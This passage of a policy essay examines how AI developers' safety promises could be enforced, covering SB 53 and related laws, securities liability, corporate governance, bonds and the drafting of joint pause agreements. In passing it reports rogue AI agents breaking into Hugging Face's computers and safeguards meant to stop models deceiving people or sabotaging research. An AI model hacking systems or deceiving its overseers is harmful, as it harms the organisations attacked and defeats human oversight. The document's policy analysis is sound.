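Rivals could also make a contract with one another, because a promise given in exchange for another promise can be legally binding. They would then have to agree on how much a company must pay if it breaks the contract. Courts enforce an agreed payment if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. A developer that kept its word might struggle to estimate how much money it lost when a rival skipped a safety test. Competition law may also forbid some of these agreements.

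### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, all use the safety frameworks that developers already write.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same companies | Providers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
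| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with the code as one way to show it |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
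| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Anthropic has backed both state laws and a further measure in Illinois, SB 315, according to The Decoder.

SB 53 partly solves Hobbes's problem of someone who is bound only to himself, because the state can punish a company that ignores its own framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company can still change the framework, but according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken a safeguard first and explain why up to a month later.

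The American fines are also small. By Hobbes's test, the punishment has to exceed what the company expects to gain from the breach. A company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that SB 53 fully covers, takes in enough to pay a $1 million fine in about 18 hours. The maximum European fine rises with revenue, so a developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, but only for breaking the AI Act, because ignoring the code is not itself an offence.

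Because companies write their own frameworks, they also have a reason to keep them modest. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as proof that it will file one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic could reply that keeping the two separate lets it be more ambitious in the Responsible Scaling Policy, because a cautious lawyer would delete most of its ambitions if each one could lead to a fine.

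SB 53 gives the fuller document some legal weight anyway. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. Anthropic could therefore break the law by claiming in its voluntary policy to run a test that it does not run. It would face less legal risk if it stopped running the test and said so, provided that its official framework did not require the test.

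### The first alleged breaches of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with that rating, to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI had apparently not applied these safeguards.

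According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework was ambiguous, and had explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

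When a contract clause is ambiguous, courts often choose the reading that is worse for whoever wrote it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a strong reason to write clearly. SB 53 has no such rule, so OpenAI could benefit from its own bad drafting unless a judge decided otherwise.

In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation. It said OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its Astra models, including for loss of control, as the company had committed to do, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. This accusation should be easier to settle than the first, because it depends on whether a document is public. But neither appears to have led to a public finding or a fine. After the first, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

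The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap, because SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but these agents had broken into computers. Bonta's lawsuit relies on older, broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which can apply even if no one foresaw what an AI agent might do.

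OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring itself, so the requirement would have imposed a similar cost on its rivals.

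### What Amodei wants Congress to require

A developer that is willing to be careful only if others are has good reason to want a law. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough". His November essay proposes five principles for a federal law, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes how each would work.

1. Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, instead of waiting until release, and report serious incidents.
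2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk were unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement.
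5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until their safety had improved to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no figures.

The first two would close gaps in SB 53, which lets a company set its own standard and gives California no power to stop a model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed the rules. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed in June that the government rate and assign evaluators, to stop companies from looking for a lenient one.

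Amodei's proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop the next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The wait would slow development most if research sped up dramatically, which is when Amodei thinks people would need time to study each model. If building a model takes t days and the developer must wait w days before starting work on its successor, it can complete at most 365/(t + w) generations a year. If building takes 120 days, a 90-day wait reduces the number from about three to 1.7. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would reduce it from about 36 to fewer than four. The calculation overstates the delay, because staff and older models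 could start on the successor during the wait.

### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. AI Central reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also described the leading companies' safety campaign as a moat against competitors.

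The objection has a sound economic basis. If compliance costs every company $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion. OpenAI made the same point when it was still opposing state rules, writing that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

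Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks this would make things worse, because only companies with large legal teams would take part when officials wrote the rules. But an exempt start-up has no compliance costs until it approaches the frontier, and by then it will be spending far more on computing power than on compliance. The waiting period might even help challengers, because it applies first to the company with the most capable model and gives the others time to catch up.

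Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to restrain the officials who could block a model. Hobbes had no remedy either, because his sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects and so can't break one. A statute could at least specify what officials had to prove before blocking a model, and let the developer challenge them in court. Without a statute, the companies depend on whatever the FTC or the White House decides to demand.

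A rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposes it. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could protect OpenAI from competitors and still be necessary. A legislator therefore learns little from a developer's motives, and would do better to ask whether a rule that costs less to comply with would prevent the same harm.

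### Whether the rules would be strong enough

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The speed limit restricts how often a new model can help build another, but not how much more capable each one can be. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until federal rules exist.

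Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. If they are right, a regulator that judges models one at a time will approve some it should have stopped, and its approval will make them look safe. Amodei suggests that a body such as the Commerce Department's small testing centre could set the capability limits, which could make the problem worse.

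Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei should support one if China is his only worry, so a refusal would mean he objects mainly because he believes AI can be built safely. thezvi finds little argument for that belief in the essay.

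Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it would support such a law.

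## What investors and company structure can enforce

People who buy shares that a company sells to the public can sue it if it misled them, including about safety. Anthropic took on this liability in November 2026, when it sold shares at $83 each and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts total share sales at more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft and shares that Anthropic's founders sold.

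### Safety statements as statements to investors

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement, or S-1, misstates or leaves out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For other statements, such as a chief executive's essay, investors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires them to prove that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring cases.

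The Commission has punished companies before for false reassurances about safety. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after fatal crashes. The mining company Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million in 2023 over its claims about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed in Brazil and killed 270 people.

An investor can show more easily than a consumer that a safety promise mattered, because the investor may lose money if a court or government shuts a product down.

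Securities law punishes a company for misleading investors, but a company can break a promise without losing them money. If Anthropic skipped a safety test, released a model early and earned more, its shareholders would have nothing to sue over until the truth came out and the share price fell. A company can also reduce its liability by warning investors in advance.

### What Anthropic told investors

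Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to warn investors about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company says its purpose is to develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but adds that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports.

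Anthropic also told investors that it might put this purpose before profit, delaying or abandoning opportunities even if that lowered the value of their shares in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports.

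These warnings make it legally safer for Anthropic to keep its promises, because shareholders who lose money when it delays a model can't easily claim that it misled them. But the warnings also cover losses caused by failures of its precautions.

A risk warning protects a company less if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims against Facebook for presenting the misuse of users' data as only a risk. This may help explain why Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had met its threshold for automated research. If it had sold shares the following week without disclosing this, buyers could have accused it of hiding an important fact.

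Anthropic reserved the right to slow down but did not promise to do so. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will pace development only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models inherent to staying at the frontier. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* relays Anthropic's explanation that the call mainly concerned future models that could fully automate AI research.

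Amodei went further on the day of the listing. According to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. Investors who sued over this promise would have to show that Anthropic lacked that confidence when it released a model. That is hard to prove from outside, but if a judge let the case proceed, the investors could demand the company's internal messages.

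### The pressure to keep growing

Anthropic has financial reasons to hurry, and a prospectus cannot remove them. Anews reports that it had committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion of its commitments however its business performs, and that more than 80% of its revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. Many of its customers can stop spending at any time.

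It also held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing. It can therefore afford the six-week pretraining delay it announced in November, but a pause of several years would be much harder to finance.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's duty to humanity. Anthropic nevertheless sold the shares above its target range of $70 to $78, and they rose 17% on the first day. Investors may have believed the safety promises and thought the company could afford them, or they may have assumed that Anthropic would not sacrifice much profit.

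Public shareholders cannot outvote the seven founders on most matters, because the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes. The share price can still influence the founders, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may need to raise more money. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This pledge weakens their personal motive to put profit first.

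### Who can enforce a public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. This lets directors openly and repeatedly sacrifice profit for that benefit.

Delaware lets only shareholders sue, so the people who are supposed to benefit can't. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing made this much easier. At its valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, but shareholders now need only $2 million worth of shares, which is about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A group that campaigns for AI safety could buy that many.

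A shareholder who sued the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public benefit would probably lose. Delaware law protects the directors' decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors have no guidance from the statute or the courts on how to strike that balance. Delaware created this kind of company in 2013, so shareholders have probably tested the duty very rarely. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also turn the company back into an ordinary one, unless its charter requires a larger majority.

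### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added a second safeguard in 2023, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the design, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts with the power to elect, over time, a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. They can remove the directors they elected but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

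The trust has used its power to appoint directors. According to a forum comment by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them left in May, and by his count they then held three of six seats. The trust does not appear to have removed a director or stopped a release. Kingston thought that the trustees at the time knew more about foreign policy and economics than about how people might lose control of AI.

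When Fried and Reiter examined Anthropic's trust in May, a large enough majority of investors could abolish it, a power Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. The company had not published the full details. AI Lab Watch had already argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

The founders gained much of the shareholders' power when Anthropic listed. They elect the directors whom the trust does not, and thezvi reads the filing as allowing them to overrule the trust if employees support them. The trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

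This structure protects Anthropic's promises from outside shareholders much better than from the people who made them. The founders' voting share will expire about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. Until then, rivals that rely on Anthropic's promises depend mostly on its seven founders to keep them.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's directors have stricter instructions. On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires them to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, although it owns only 26% of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto the company's actions on safety.

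The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on the foundation's control and the committee's veto before they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general could apparently intervene if the foundation appointed, or failed to remove, directors who neglected the mission. Other shareholders have much less power. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation can together remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the foundation appoints the replacements.

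The committee does not appear to have used its veto publicly. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board did use its power when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. One director said destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had opposed him stepped down.

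Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can do too much as well as too little. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company then owned by Unilever. In 2021 its independent directors announced that they would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Unilever responded by giving the distributor what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. At OpenAI, several of the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left after the board failed to remove Altman. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had worked quietly for about two decades. But OpenAI's employees were able to defeat a board that no shareholder could replace.

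A state official is harder to threaten this way because he does not depend on OpenAI's staff. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, resources or political influence to enforce the conditions. Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests that California has the will, although he sued under other laws.

### Posting a bond

None of these structures automatically makes a company pay when it breaks a promise. A bond would, because the company would deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if it cheated. The deposit would also make the promise easier to believe, since the company would have something to lose by breaking it. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed similar arrangements in *Credible Commitments* (1983), comparing them to the hostages that rulers once exchanged.

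Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a promise, has a probability p of getting caught, and has posted a bond of B. Breaking the promise costs it pB on average, so the bond deters it if pB is greater than G, or

B > G/p.

If a breach would gain a developer $10 billion, the bond must exceed $20 billion to deter it at a 50% chance of detection, and $100 billion at a 10% chance. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would deter only breaches worth less than $500,000 at a 50% chance of detection.

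The judge may also take an honest company's bond by mistake. If the chance of this is 5%, a $20 billion bond costs an honest company $1 billion on average. Honesty is then more profitable than cheating only if B exceeds G/(p − 0.05), which is about $22.2 billion in the first example.

Anthropic could afford a bond of that size, but a start-up could not. Even Anthropic could not post one large enough to deter a company that expected to win the whole race. If the gain were $1 trillion, the bond would have to exceed $2 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth when it listed. Its computing contracts already have the opposite effect of a bond. They penalize Anthropic for pausing, since it must pay for much of the capacity even if the chips sit idle.

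A rival should not receive the forfeited money, because it would profit from alleging a breach. Williamson similarly recognised that whoever holds a valuable hostage may be tempted to keep it. A bank could hold the bond and pay it to a charity that none of the parties controls. An independent arbitrator could decide whether the company had cheated, using facts from embedded evaluators, though employees might tell the evaluators less if a frank answer could cost the company $20 billion.

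The arbitrator's job would be easier if the agreement defined a breach as an event with a clear record, such as starting a training run before an agreed date. A drafter could also use a standby letter of credit, under which a bank must pay when it receives a specified document, such as the arbitrator's decision. This would reduce the risk that a court would treat the forfeit as a punishment and refuse to enforce it, though the company could still sue afterwards to recover the money. No frontier developer appears to have posted such a bond.

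Insurers could put similar pressure on developers by charging careless ones more, as the nuclear industry's insurer did, but there is little sign that they have done so. Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. An insurer that doesn't cover a catastrophe has no financial reason to ask how a developer would prevent one. Insurers are more likely to set conditions for covering smaller losses. Many already cover cyberattacks only for businesses that use two-step logins, and they could require an AI developer to isolate the systems on which it tests its models.

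## How to write a promise to pause if others pause

A bond can show that a company means to keep its word, but the company may still refuse to pause alone. A conditional pause addresses this by requiring each company to pause only if its rivals do. AI developers have discussed such pauses for years but have not produced a text that a rival could sign.

### Offers, requests and approval

An offer commits its maker to do something if the other side does something. OpenAI came close to making such an offer in its charter of April 2018. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that nears artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI does. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Assisting a rival goes further than pausing, but OpenAI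 decides whether the rival's values are good enough, and it does not appear ever to have invoked the clause.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a looser answer at Davos in January 2026. A Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, and he said he thought so. The condition was so demanding that he risked very little by agreeing.

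As the press describes it, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is vaguer than the pledge that Tech Trenches mocked. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to help build systems for this but gave no specifics. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must set the rules.

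Other proposals were requests, such as the open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Few of its signatories ran a company that could have paused. Elon Musk signed it and launched xAI a few months later.

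In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signatories could have slowed their own companies, or at least argued for it internally, but they instead asked a government for the means to slow everyone. They explained that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves.

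In step two of Amodei's September plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law requires it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a checkpoint. A model that can break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. The companies could also limit computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) contrasts Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators, which burdens Anthropic whatever its rivals do, with the later steps, which mainly serve to bind competitors.

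OpenAI's 30 November call for shared limits was not an offer either. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman name no rival whose agreement would trigger a pause at OpenAI and give no figure for the first limit. Altman described the call as "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Most of what company leaders have said about pacing expresses approval without committing them to anything. Musk's whole response to Amodei's plan was "Dario is right". According to Berkowitz, Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) records that a few days earlier, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed.

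### What has to stop

According to Lawfare, the most developed scheme for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes after the danger has been investigated and reduced enough to meet an agreed safety threshold.

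A developer that must pause alone has a strong reason not to report a failed test. It falls less far behind if its rivals have to pause too. But those rivals then have a reason to insist that their models are not similar to the one that failed, so the agreement has to define similarity, perhaps by the computing power used in training or by scores on the same test.

The drafter also has to decide which work stops. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers within a jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. A capability limit targets the danger directly, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until its developer has at least partly trained it. A ban on starting large pretraining runs is easier to apply, but companies could move their chips to reinforcement learning and keep improving existing models. A ban on all training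 would stop safety research that depends on training models. If the text exempts such research, someone other than the company should decide what qualifies.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. The first version of a pause should therefore cover work that inspectors can already check, even if other work is more dangerous. Its signatories can extend it as inspection improves.

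### Who has to join first

In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks tells OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Amodei that they have a duopoly at the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. It is doubtful that two companies would be enough, because Google might overtake both if they stopped. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

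Requiring everyone to join creates the opposite problem, because any one company can then prevent the pause. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later it still has not. A drafter could name only the companies within, say, six months of the best model, and release them from the promise if an outsider came that close.

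Once the drafter has a list, an assurance contract can protect whoever signs early, because it binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding often works this way, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target. Similarly, several American states have agreed to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined.

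In the earlier example, a first performer gains 4 if its rivals follow and loses 6 if they don't. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that they will join and, if they do, an 80% chance that they will keep their word. If it pauses first, it has a 56% chance of success (0.7 × 0.8) and loses 0.4 on average. If it instead signs an assurance contract, it loses nothing when the others stay out. When they join, it gains 2 on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6), so the average gain from signing is 1.4 (0.7 × 2).

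The contract does not address the fear that rivals will sign and then cheat. If there is only a 50% chance that they keep their word, the agreement is worth −1 once it takes effect, and a company that expects this should not sign. A rival's signature doesn't offer much reassurance, because a company that plans to cheat loses nothing by signing and may trigger everyone else's restraint. Requiring a deposit with each signature would make signing less attractive to cheats.

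### Stopping together or in stages

If every company stops on the same day, none has to go first. But a common date can be unfair. A company that has just finished a large training run loses little from a six-week ban on new runs, while a company about to begin one may lose six weeks. The agreement could instead delay each company's next run by six weeks. An evaluator would have to record the planned start dates before negotiations began, or companies would have a reason to claim earlier ones.

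Pausing in stages helps when companies cannot stop together or do not trust one another enough to risk a long pause. In the earlier example, the company that pauses first needs to be more than 60% confident that the others will follow. Suppose it begins with a short pause that risks a loss of only 1, and that if the others follow, this leads to the full pause and its gain of 4. It then needs to be more than 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, confident that they will follow.

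That figure assumes that a rival that completes the first stage will certainly complete the rest. A patient cheat would behave well for two weeks in order to persuade the others to stop for six months. Let r be the chance that a rival that has completed the first stage also completes the main one. If the main stage still brings a gain of 4 or a loss of 6, it is worth 10r − 6 on average, and the confidence needed to begin the first stage rises to

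1/(10r − 5).

The first performer needs to be 33% confident that its rival will complete the first stage when r is 80%, and 50% confident when r is 70%. If r is 60% or less, the first stage is not worth any risk, because it leads only to a gamble that the first performer should refuse.

The drafter can reduce this danger by dividing the main stage too, so that no stage puts much more at risk than the one before. Evidence about each stage also has to arrive before the next begins, so a two-week trial is useless as a test if inspectors need a month to find out whether anyone cheated.

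### Evidence, breaches and responses

According to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), rival companies would probably check that nobody was secretly working during a pause. Rivals who inspected one another would see one another's secrets, so embedded evaluators are likely to be more acceptable. The agreement should list the records that evaluators can inspect, such as logs of which jobs ran on which chips. It should also treat a missing record as a breach, because otherwise a company could hide a training run by not keeping the log.

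If each signatory can decide for itself whether another has cheated, a company that regrets signing will be tempted to find a breach. A panel that no single company controls should decide instead, and it needs a deadline, because a ruling that takes three months would come too late for a six-week pause.

The simplest response to a breach is to release everyone, but then one company can end the pause by cheating. A narrower response would let the others restart as early as the offender did, but no earlier. This limits the damage but does not punish the offender, who at worst ends up level with its rivals. The agreement could also require the offender to wait longer before its next training run or forfeit its deposit.

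### How the pause ends

Everyone can check whether a fixed end date has passed. But companies can stockpile chips and prepare their next runs during the pause, then race to make up the lost time. They also have less reason to comply towards the end, unless they expect to make another agreement. A condition such as "until the models are safe" avoids these problems only if someone can tell when the companies have met it.

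A drafter can set an end date and allow extensions. If the pause ends on that date unless the signatories renew it, companies will be more willing to sign because they cannot be trapped in it, but one impatient company may be able to block a renewal. If the pause continues past that date until the signatories vote to end it, a cautious minority may be able to prolong it indefinitely.

A first agreement among four companies might read:

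> Once all four companies have signed, none will start a pretraining run of more than 10²⁷ operations for six weeks. Evaluators from an agreed list will inspect each company's computing records weekly. A missing record counts as a breach. An independent panel will rule on any complaint within ten days. If it finds a company started early, the others may start early by the same number of days, and the offender will wait an extra six weeks before its next run. The pause ends after six weeks unless all four companies renew it.

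The figures are only illustrations, and competition lawyers would have to read the text before anyone signed. Under the agreement, companies could still release models and improve existing ones, so it would add little time for safety research. Its main benefit would be to show whether the companies can keep a small agreement before they attempt a larger one.

### OpenAI and Anthropic pause first

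A company can also stop without an agreement and hope that others follow. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), written during the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood advised a government to announce a small concession in advance, invite the other side to match it, make the concession easy to verify, and continue for a while even if the other side did not respond. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the test ban treaty was ready to sign.

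OpenAI's pauses were not opening moves of this kind. Altman said that the July attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. According to its own *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it later said that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

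Anthropic had also paused some training by early September. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' statement with prompting both companies' pauses. The AI commentator Roon welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything. Rivals could learn little from these pauses about whether the companies would cooperate in future, because a company may stop to repair its own systems but be unwilling to hold back when they seem to work.

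Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run was a better signal, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would recover some but not most of the lost time.

However, the delay met few of Osgood's conditions. Anthropic had decided on it by 26 October, when it told prospective investors that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches. The delay was well under way when Amodei presented it as a step he hoped others would find useful. He asked Congress for a law, but did not say that Anthropic would wait longer if a particular rival matched the delay.

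No rival appears to have announced a matching delay. OpenAI replied with its proposal for shared limits, and *Path to Astra* and its September pause both came too early to be responses. Google expressed general approval of pacing in September but still released Gemini 4 models. Those releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they aren't evidence that Google refused to follow. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the pretraining delay, so rivals watching its products would have seen no sign of restraint.

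Outsiders have only limited evidence that Anthropic postponed anything. Tech Trenches believes it did, because a company can be held legally liable for a false statement in a prospectus. METR's embedded team could check the original start date if Anthropic gave it the planning records, and could confirm when the run begins. OpenAI's November statement likewise gives no start or end date for its September pause and no figures for the cost.

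Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that investors did not regard the delay as expensive, because the shares also joined a major stock index that day, and funds that track the index had to buy them.

### Whether to pause at all

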